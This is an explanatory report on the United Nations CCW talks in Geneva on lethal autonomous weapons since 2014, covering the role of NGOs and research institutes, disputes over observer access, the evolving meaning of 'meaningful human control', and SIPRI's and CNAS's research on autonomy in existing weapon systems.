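# Researchers and NGOs in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since 2014

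## What are the Geneva talks, and how do outside groups take part in them?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty. The central question is whether existing law is enough or states need a new treaty. Only states can decide that, but roboticists, human rights lawyers, disarmament campaigners, think tanks, a UN research institute and the Red Cross have taken part from the start. Some of them had been asking for such talks for years before governments agreed to hold them.

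### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and its five protocols set limits on particular weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The treaty had 117 parties when the talks on autonomous weapons began and now has 128. Campaigners often point to Protocol IV, in which states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they had come into use.

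States decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News (2026) reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Agreements that do pass tend to go only as far as the least willing state will accept. The rule also covers procedure, so one state can hold up a meeting by refusing its agenda. Many other forums would settle such a dispute by majority vote, but the CCW does not have that option, according to Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who believes CCW consensus has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

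One argument for the forum is that the main military powers attend, since a state that can veto the outcome has little reason to stay away. Laura Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that China, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that called the CCW the right or the most appropriate place for the subject in 2024. Brazil, which wants a treaty, agreed that having every major player present is an advantage but warned against using it to excuse indefinite delay.

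### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The term used in the talks is "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners say "killer robots". A drone whose pilot picks each target over a video link falls outside the definition given above. Air-defence systems that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves, which navies have used for decades, are harder to classify. A broad definition includes them, but a narrow one may not cover any existing weapon.

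Delegations disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon at their first meeting, in May 2014. The fullest record of the disagreement is Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. France took a narrow view, excluding existing automated and remotely controlled systems and associating autonomy with unpredictable action and a lack of human supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged delegates to focus on "science fact" rather than science fiction and look at weapons that already had some autonomy in limited tasks. The United States saw a spectrum with "no clean dividing lines". Most delegations thought it too early to settle on a definition, though the chair's summary named the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention as a key element. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the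 "critical functions" of a weapon, a term that recurs throughout the talks.

### How the subject reached Geneva

Academics took up the issue first. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which immediately began calling for an international meeting. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. Wareham, who works for Human Rights Watch, describes it as the first in-depth report on autonomous weapons by a non-profit organisation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013.

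The following month Christof Heyns, a law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council that called for a moratorium. Twenty states replied in the debate, and several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the subject moved to the CCW. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was due to chair that year's CCW meeting and signalled that he intended to propose a mandate there.

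On 15 November 2013 the parties agreed to hold four days of informal discussion in May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies", with the chair reporting on his own responsibility. A single objection would have blocked the decision. By then 44 states had spoken publicly about the weapons, all for the first time in 2013.

Informal meetings of experts followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, where participants exchanged views but took no decisions. At the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference in December 2016, states replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE consists of national delegations and is open to every party to the CCW. Its most recent mandate (United Nations, 2025) gave it ten days of meetings a year and required it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

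### The groups

The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) set up to win a ban. By the end of 2014 it had more than 50 members in over two dozen countries. Three of its co-founders matter most here. Human Rights Watch, a large international group based in New York, supplied the first coordinator, Wareham, and much of the legal research. Article 36 is a small British group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control". It is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. ICRAC brought the scientists and philosophers.

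The ICRC is a Geneva-based humanitarian body with a recognised role in the law of war under the Geneva Conventions. It is unconnected with ICRAC, does not belong to the Campaign, and speaks to governments in its own name. The research institutes do not belong to the Campaign either. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN that depends largely on voluntary funding. The Netherlands and Switzerland supported the 18-month project on autonomous weapons that it began in 2014. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that Sweden's parliament founded in 1966. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank close to the defence establishment. Its main speaker in Geneva was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 US directive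 on autonomy in weapons.

### The meeting of May 2014

The first informal meeting, held from 13 to 16 May 2014, is the clearest example of how such groups gain a hearing. The UN secretariat called the turnout a record for a meeting of its kind, though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' own pages differ slightly on the number of states. Wareham gives 87 in one place and 86 in another, with the 86 made up of 74 parties and signatories and 12 observer states. The Campaign's *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, written as the meeting closed, also gives 87, but its breakdown of 71 and 12 adds up to 83. The Campaign's year-end review, *2014* (2014), gives 86, which is the safest figure because it is the only total that matches its breakdown.

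Campaigners met Simon-Michel in December 2013 to discuss the plan for the May meeting. UNIDIR and the Geneva Academy convened specialists in France the same week, the London think tank Chatham House held a conference in February, and the ICRC brought together experts and officials from 21 states in March. Delegates who attended these gatherings had already heard many of the arguments by May.

The 18 invited experts had the most prominent places at the meeting, and their talks opened each thematic session. Two of them led ICRAC. Sharkey, its chair, debated the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who held that well-designed machines might behave more ethically than human soldiers and that a ban was premature. Asaro, the vice-chair, spoke on ethics. Scharre warned delegates in the opening technical session not to "anthropomorphize machines", which respond to inputs and do not make decisions. Heyns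 spoke in one of the legal sessions. None of the 18 was a woman, and women in the Campaign's delegation met during the week to discuss how to respond. Article 36 later drew up a list of men who pledged to refuse places on all-male panels.

NGOs also spoke in their own right. The Campaign had its own nameplate, and its coordinator spoke at the beginning and end of the meeting. Eight member organisations also made statements. NGOs could join the discussion after the expert talks. Heather Roff of ICRAC, for instance, asked how autonomous weapons would behave when communications failed in battle.

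NGOs handed out printed material throughout the week. Human Rights Watch brought a new report on human rights law and a handout of twelve key arguments. Article 36 brought an updated memo to delegates, and Mines Action Canada gave out pens and a leaflet on the blinding-laser protocol. Reaching Critical Will, a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, printed a daily bulletin of two to six pages and gave it to every delegation. For small missions that cannot staff every session, such a bulletin may be the most practical help an NGO can offer. It also lets the NGO choose which remarks to highlight.

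The Campaign also ran four side events, one a day. A side event is a panel, briefing or screening held alongside the official programme, usually between sessions. The four covered the legal, technical and ethical problems and the way forward, and each drew more than 100 delegates and ended with questions. Side events continue, and a listing by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows Stop Killer Robots holding one at the GGE session of March 2026. As part of its press work, the Campaign briefed 20 members of the UN correspondents' association on the eve of the meeting and released a statement by Nobel peace laureates in favour of a ban.

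All this took a delegation of 40 campaigners, more than most governments could send. On the last day, 14 of the 26 states that spoke acknowledged civil society's part, and Simon-Michel remarked on the "copious media coverage". The Campaign made that count itself, and diplomats can thank NGOs without committing to anything. Attendance at the side events is better evidence that delegates valued the NGOs' contribution, because they could have spent the lunch break elsewhere.

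### "Slaughterbots"

At the best-known side event, held in November 2017 during the first session of the GGE, the Campaign screened a short film called *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had made the film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

The film opens at a product launch, where a chief executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. The executive tells the audience that swarms of these drones can kill selected people and leave everyone else unharmed. News reports then show unknown attackers using them to murder senators of one party in the US Capitol, and later students who had shared a political video online. At the end, Russell warns that the film shows the result of combining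 and miniaturising technologies that already exist. The film drew millions of views online.

Scharre answered in December 2017 with an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". Scharre accepted that small armed drones were feasible and that terrorists might use them, but found the other assumptions behind the mass-killing scenario questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would appear, that states could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could then mount large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought the film a poor basis for policy.

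Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They saw no reason to expect that arms makers would refrain from mass production if the law allowed it, or that a reliable defence against swarms was coming. Once factories mass-produced the drones, some would reach the arms market, as rifles do. On this view, a treaty would work by preventing large-scale manufacture, even if it did not stop every terrorist from building a device at home.

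The two sides agreed about most of the hardware. They disagreed about what governments and arms makers would do with it, and the film's dramatised future could not settle that. The film also didn't fit the subject of the meeting where it was shown. Its victims are civilians murdered far from any battlefield, which is already a crime, whereas the GGE was discussing how armies may fight. The film plainly drew attention to a slow diplomatic process, though view counts are little evidence of its effect on delegates.

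### The limits on access

Ray Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that NGOs attend the CCW as observers, a category that also includes international organisations and states outside the treaty. Observers have no vote. Because the CCW works by consensus, this means in practice that they cannot block a decision by withholding consent, as a state party can.

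States can also keep outside groups out of discussions. They negotiated the outcome of the annual CCW meeting in November 2023 entirely in private, as recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. During 2024 the chair of the GGE held separate informal consultations for parties and for observers, which Human Rights Watch regretted. NGOs could still give their opinions, but they could not hear the states' replies to one another.

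States have even disputed whether outside groups may speak. In 2023 Russia objected to observers' participation, and states got round the objection by holding the whole meeting informally. In 2024 Russia offered to confirm the rules of procedure if "non-governmental entities" could attend and submit papers but each speak only once, informally, after states had finished all their substantive business, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria, Germany, Japan, the United States and others refused. Austria pointed out that a state could already raise a point of order against a political speech. The meeting again went ahead informally, and Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots all spoke, but the argument had taken up most of the first of three days. A year later states cut the annual meeting to a single day, and *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella,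 2025) records that it lasted 31 minutes.

The head of Russia's delegation explained its reasoning in a November 2025 statement, *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025). Russia considers the chapter on observers too vague and denies that it gives them any automatic right to address formal sessions. It also said its limits were a way to save time. In reply, Australia's *Working paper* (2025), submitted on behalf of Australia and 49 other states, defended full participation as established practice and noted that the ICRC and civil society had been integral to the development of the CCW itself.

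The dispute resumed in November 2026, just before the Review Conference that was to decide the future of the talks. At two smaller CCW meetings, Russia insisted that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day, and that the segment stop if any party complained that a remark was political. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. On 16 November, Russia also blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

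The European Union was the main target. It has attended as an observer since 1995 and has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. At one of the smaller meetings, the Russian delegate accused it of abusing its status. But the conditions covered every observer, as Løvold notes, and Russia's 2025 text had named regional organisations and NGOs together, so NGOs faced the same restrictions as the EU.

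It is less certain what NGOs lost in practice. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report that Russia kept out observers, including the EU, and that the talks continued informally, but she does not say how NGOs fared. In 2024, the informal format had left NGOs free to speak. It could not have got them into the last stage of the bargaining, which took place in a closed meeting, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. There, in the early hours of 21 November, states agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, without opening treaty negotiations.

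## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and what became of it in the talks?

Few governments in Geneva deny that people should keep some control over weapons that pick their own targets, but there is disagreement about how much and when. The phrase "meaningful human control", which came from an NGO, framed the argument for most of a decade, but its use spread much faster than agreement on what it required.

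### Where the phrase came from

Experts whom ICRAC convened in Berlin in 2010 warned of the loss of human control over weapons, and the US Defense Department used the words "human control" in its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" in April 2013, in a commentary on British policy, and developed the idea in a memo for delegates to the CCW meeting that November. UNIDIR recounted this history in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014).

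Article 36's full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Other users soon dropped the last three words, and UNIDIR noticed that they meant different things by the shorter phrase. Some wanted control over weapon systems, some over the critical functions, and some over each attack. An army may control a weapon system by deciding when to deploy it, without anyone controlling a particular strike.

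UNIDIR nevertheless thought the phrase could help the talks. Diplomats with no technical training could follow it, and it shifted their attention from guesses about future machines to what they expected of people. It also fitted the law of war, which already presumes human judgment, and left room for ethics. UNIDIR compared it with two other ideas from the May 2014 meeting. One was to ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with the law. Engineers could in theory measure that, but test conditions may not match a battlefield, and the approach assumes that existing law already covers every ethical concern. The other was to require that a human intend each killing, which leaves open whether a programmer's intention would count. UNIDIR thought human control could include both ideas, but presented it as a way to discuss the problem and "not a solution". It left questions for states,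 including how anyone could keep control when an enemy jams communications.

Interest in human control grew quickly. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard's human rights clinic for the April 2016 meeting, counts at least nine states that raised the subject in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. Some of them said "appropriate" or "effective" instead of "meaningful", so the figures show interest in the subject more than support for Article 36's version of it.

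### What control consists of

The fullest statement of that version, also from April 2016, is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36. It starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The second premise is more demanding in practice, because a weapon can have a human operator at every step and still lack substantive human control.

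Roff and Moyes then named four elements of control, which Article 36 explained further in a companion paper:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and makes sense to the people who use it.
- **Accurate information for the user.** Commanders understand the outcome they want, the weapon and the surroundings. They know, for example, which objects the sensors will accept as targets, including objects that nobody meant to hit.
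- **Timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention.** Information goes stale, so a person has to start the attack while it still holds. A weapon that operates for a long time may need a means of stopping it.
- **Accountability.** This extends beyond the commander to those who build and maintain the system and supply its information.

They set no minimum standard for any of these and said that setting one would be a political decision. Article 36 did suggest, as a rule of thumb, that in equally complex surroundings a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less control, because people move about and commanders' aims change. A wide stretch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a few city streets.

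### Why control attaches to each attack

Article 36 chose the word "attacks" because the law of war applies its rules to each attack. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means that spare civilians where feasible, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Only people can carry these duties. If a machine fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, a commander has to judge beforehand whether the results will be lawful. Article 36 inferred that a machine may not set its own objective or go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

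The underlying fear was that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack". If a general could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single legal judgment at the start would cover them all, including some that would be unlawful if judged separately. Roff and Moyes therefore placed control at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgment, and did not accept orders from higher up as a substitute. Article 36 used the same argument against relying on national weapons reviews, since the weapons under review might loosen the legal tests that reviewers apply.

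Both papers acknowledge a gap in the argument. One attack can involve several strikes on several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart in space or time those strikes may be. Governments that object to the word "meaningful" can therefore dispute the word "attack" in much the same way.

### Four other accounts

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, and Paul Scharre used current military practice as their guide in a CNAS primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). According to UNIDIR, Scharre had already objected in 2014 that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at that year's meeting. The primer's own test has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful; and designers, testers and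 trainers have done what is needed for effective control. An operator can pass this test without seeing the target or approving every strike.

Noel Sharkey of ICRAC graded control by who does what. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), give a slightly modified version of the scale:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
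3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it first.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks within a mission set at activation, with no further human part.

Sharkey accepted the first level, and the second if the person really deliberates. Sharkey rejected the third because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation, and the fourth because having little time to veto makes that tendency worse. The fifth level involves no human control.

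Human Rights Watch wanted humans to control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, and argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. It gave moral, legal and practical reasons, arguing that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, that it would struggle to tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, and that commanders would probably escape punishment for crimes they could not have prevented. Its memorandum also cited precedents such as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote command.

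The United States preferred "judgment" to "control". Its directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Israel also favoured "judgment", and said that armed forces already exercise it when they design, test and deploy weapons, so no new requirement was needed. Human Rights Watch thought that the American wording had much the same aim, but that "control" was more likely to ensure that someone could reverse a machine's decision. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) treats control as the means by which people apply their judgment to the machine.

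### One weapon, several answers

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, illustrates the differences. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles and searches for radar signals. When it detects a suitable one, it dives on the source and explodes. A newer version can search for up to nine hours. Nobody approves the particular radar it hits. Suppose a commander launches one in the morning over a district with three known radar sites, and in the afternoon the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital and switches it on.

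This is the fifth level on Sharkey's scale, and there was no human control from the moment of launch, wherever the radar was. Human Rights Watch's definition leads to the same result, since the weapon both selects and attacks the target.

Under Article 36's elements, the answer depends more on the circumstances. Harpy is predictable in one respect, because it attacks radars and little else. But the commander's picture of the district is hours old, and without a link for calling the weapon off, no one can intervene in time. Most of the objection would no longer apply if the commander had sent it against one located radar for ten minutes. The CNAS test depends on what the commander knew at launch. Good reason to expect only isolated military radars in the district might be enough, though it weakens with every hour of flight.

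The American formula is the easiest to satisfy, because a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. But a commander can do this without keeping control afterward. The commander in the example may have judged well in the morning and still be unable to do anything about the hospital in the afternoon.

All five accounts would rule out launching a Harpy without knowing what it attacks or what lies below. They disagree about whether a person must choose the actual target or may choose a kind of target, a place and a period and leave the rest to the weapon. They also disagree about how far existing weapons should shape the standard. Horowitz and Scharre thought a standard that ordinary weapons fail is probably a bad one. Human Rights Watch was willing for states to give up existing weapons, as they had done with mines. Roff and Moyes left open how far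 current practice should set the norm. UNIDIR, which listed Harpy among weapons already in service, relayed Scharre's question of why so few countries have deployed such systems when the technology is fairly accessible.

### Is the phrase empty?

Critics complained early on that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states described the control they had in mind, and suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase only because governments had not invented it. By 2017 it was calling the phrase a placeholder. This is a fair answer to complaints about the adjective, but it also concedes that the phrase doesn't specify what control is required, so governments can all endorse it while expecting to define it differently.

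UNIDIR had a better defence of leaving the term undefined. It argued that the law of war contains other terms that treaties don't define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and that these are still useful. The comparison holds only in part, because the 1977 protocol spells out what makes an attack indiscriminate, and nothing comparable existed for human control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to define meaningful human control. They acknowledged in 2019 that the requirement was "little more than an empty box" and blamed the search for one formula to fit every weapon. They considered a Dutch proposal, under which commanders would exercise control when planning a mission, too loose for a weapon that loiters while conditions below it change. But they argued that strict rules for every weapon would also restrict defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down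 incoming rockets and which few people object to.

They began instead with the purposes of control, which should stop malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone legally answerable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. The first two of Sharkey's levels would be the default for all weapons. States could then agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A purely defensive system might need only a supervisor with a veto. A weapon that attacks people in a place without civilians would need human approval of each target. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would make the requirement stricter again, so a Harpy on a long search would fall under the strict default.

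This gives the term content and shows that control can vary with the weapon without becoming meaningless. But it is politically difficult. States would have to agree on each exception, and the strict rule would apply where they did not, so the burden would fall on governments that want the weapons. Those governments are the least likely to accept such a default, and any one of them can block it in the CCW. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves doubted that the forum would soon take up a negotiating mandate on human control, given American opposition.

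### The wording from 2018 to 2026

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". The 11 guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in November 2019 do not contain the phrase. They state that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms, should ensure compliance with the law. Requiring human responsibility is weaker than requiring human control, because a state could hold the commander in the Harpy example responsible for a strike that the commander had no means of stopping.

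The word "control" returned with a new adjective in the drafts that the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated from 2024. The version of 8 November 2024, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have prohibited the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This wording combined Article 36's term, "control", with the American term, "judgement". It also let control vary with the circumstances, as Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed, but without their strict default. Delegates were still debating the meaning of the phrase in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

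In the next draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the chair moved human control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The move mattered legally because it implied that human control was a separate duty and more than a restatement of the law of war.

By the summer of 2026 the main provision was paragraph 36 of a draft final report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists the parts it wanted states to keep: a responsible chain of command, limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements, a rule that only a human may change the target or mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. These resemble the concerns of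 the NGO Article 36. The list does not require a person to approve each target, so it might have allowed a Harpy on a short flight that its crew could call off.

The GGE adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, counted as the 4th because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" while delegates finished. Paragraph 25 covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that the capability test is broad and might even cover sensors that merely could feed a targeting network. A United Nations transcript of the last day records the chair's understanding that the description still covers a weapon that finds individual objects itself after people choose only a class of targets. He did not mention Harpy,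 but its search for any enemy radar seems to fit.

The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged afterwards. The group had asked states to put the word "human" before both "control" and "judgment". The chair and the Turkish delegation each spoke of "control and human judgment", which suggests that only "judgment" kept the word.

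Other wording disappeared in the final week. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on changes, and the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to ethics and the design and development of weapons. Deleting the first four terms removed most of what Roff and Moyes had put at the head of their list. Their other elements were better preserved. When the chair presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, he pointed to measures on accountability and to a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

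Governments that joined the consensus interpreted the result very differently. Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. Russia called human control important but said states should decide its forms for themselves. Austria, which regretted the late deletions, said humans must always remain in control and wanted the text to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol. These differences seem to strongly support the old objection that talk of human control postpones the argument. Still, the GGE's report, according to the chair, specifies how people are to exercise control, which the 2019 principles had left almost entirely open.

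The word "meaningful" survived mainly among the groups that had promoted it. UNODA's programme for the last session included a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had still judged the March draft by whether it secured meaningful human control. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to governments published on 18 November during the Review Conference, also used the phrase in its headline.

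## What did the research institutes find about autonomy in weapons, and how was it used?

Delegates could hardly decide how much human control a weapon needed without knowing which weapons they meant. For the first three years, they did not agree on whether autonomous weapons existed. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a primer for SIPRI, blamed this disagreement on the rival definitions states had brought to the meetings. Under British military doctrine, for example, a system counted as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction", and no weapon of the time met that standard.

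### The spread of "critical functions"

The approach that gained the most support began with a 2012 Pentagon directive, which described autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The ICRC built on this wording, defining selecting to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking to include intercepting, damaging or destroying it. It presented this definition of the critical functions at the CCW meeting of April 2015. The ICRC held its first expert meeting in 2014 and its second, on autonomy in the critical functions, in March 2016, four weeks before the next CCW meeting.

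Under this approach, a gun that selects its own targets counts as an autonomous weapon even if its software is crude, but a weapon that only flies or navigates by itself does not. In a March 2016 working paper, Switzerland offered a related definition based on tasks governed by the law of war, "notably in the targeting cycle". By the end of that year, Boulanin saw growing agreement among delegates and experts that the critical functions were the real concern. Amoroso and Tamburrini later observed that most legal and ethical debate rested on this shared understanding. The GGE's 2026 report still describes these weapons in much the same way. The United States and the ICRC used almost the same definition but disagreed about whether the weapons needed new law.

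### SIPRI's count of existing systems

Once critical functions were the test, researchers could look for weapons that met it. SIPRI began doing so in February 2016, with funding from the German, Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries. Its full study, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), came out in November 2017, the month the GGE first met.

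Boulanin and Verbruggen covered twelve large arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They drew on industry guides, company websites, press reports, NGO reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and colour-coded their findings by reliability, since manufacturers exaggerate and many details are secret.

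By April 2017 they had 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. Autonomy most often helped a system to move, as it did in 277 of them. In 154 it supported some part of targeting. Those 154 break down as follows:

- In 50, software helps to find and rank targets, but a person decides whether to fire.
- Another 49 can attack without an operator's direct involvement.
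- For 31, public sources did not show whether the system could fire by itself.
- The other 24 are surveillance systems, nearly all known to be unarmed, that pass target information to someone else.

The figure of 49 matters most for the Geneva talks, but it counts models rather than the number of weapons armies own. The dataset as a whole also includes systems that were still in development or that their makers had cancelled. Boulanin and Verbruggen left out guided missiles and torpedoes because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. The count therefore omits the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and choose which to hit.

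Leaving guided munitions aside, four classes of weapon could do the whole job of finding and attacking a target:

| Class | What it does | What SIPRI found | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems | Shoot down missiles, rockets and aircraft | At least 89 countries have them | An operator approves each launch, or supervises and can abort |
| Active protection systems | Stop missiles and rockets aimed at armoured vehicles | 17 models, from nine producing countries | No time for approval, though a crew can switch the system off |
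| Robotic sentry guns | Guard borders and bases against people | Three models, from Israel and South Korea | Known users have a person decide whether to fire |
| Loitering weapons | Circle over an area, then dive on a target | Four operational models able to attack unaided, all Israeli | Most models are remotely controlled; full autonomy seems reserved for attacks on air defences |

Most of these weapons are defensive, and people use the autonomous mode when an incoming missile leaves no time to react. Loitering weapons were the only offensive class in the dataset, and even they are not always used autonomously. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian targets with the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, in April 2016, but reportedly kept an operator in charge. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to fire by itself, then added safeguards because prospective buyers feared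 mistakes. According to DODAAM, every customer now requires a person to unlock the gun and give the order to shoot.

The software was simple. Target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, compares sensor readings with stored patterns, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, checks whether an object is heading for the ship and how fast it is moving. Sentry guns respond to heat and motion and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Target recognition performance drops quickly in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Machine learning, in which software derives patterns from examples, was still experimental in weapons in 2017, partly because engineers could not predict how it would respond to unfamiliar data.

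Boulanin and Verbruggen also examined what was driving autonomy in weapons and what was holding it back. Armed forces wanted speed, reach, savings on personnel, and weapons that work when an enemy jams communications. American strategy mattered too, because Russia and China were reacting to it. The obstacles were unreliable technology, cost, the law, public opposition and distrust among soldiers themselves. The history of loitering weapons suggests that armies do not adopt everything engineers can build. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each began developing versions that could attack without human help, then dropped them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of the controversy. The US Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon it could not control at all times.

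In eight recommendations, they asked the GGE to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS as a category, and to consider how autonomy changes human control instead of when it becomes "full". They suggested working through real cases, such as loitering weapons, and looking beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing. They also asked for a clearer account of machine learning and for advice from carmakers and aerospace companies, which already test automated systems for safety. Finally, they recommended that any controls leave civilian research alone and that states consider how to keep terrorists from arming commercial robots.

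### Scharre on how autonomous weapons fail

SIPRI mainly documented how these weapons work. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a CNAS study, examined what happens when they fail. Scharre set law and ethics aside and assumed a weapon that works properly under most conditions. The risk then depends on how likely the weapon is to fail and how much harm it could do before anyone can stop it, which Scharre called "damage potential". Damage potential rises with the warhead's size, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's speed and range, and the delay before a person can intervene.

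To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre imagined four anti-radar weapons with the same faulty sensor, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy has hours to search and is more likely to make a mistake, but it can destroy only one target. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One needs its operator's approval for each shot, so the operator can stop the attack after the first mistake. The other needs no approval and may keep attacking until it runs out of missiles.

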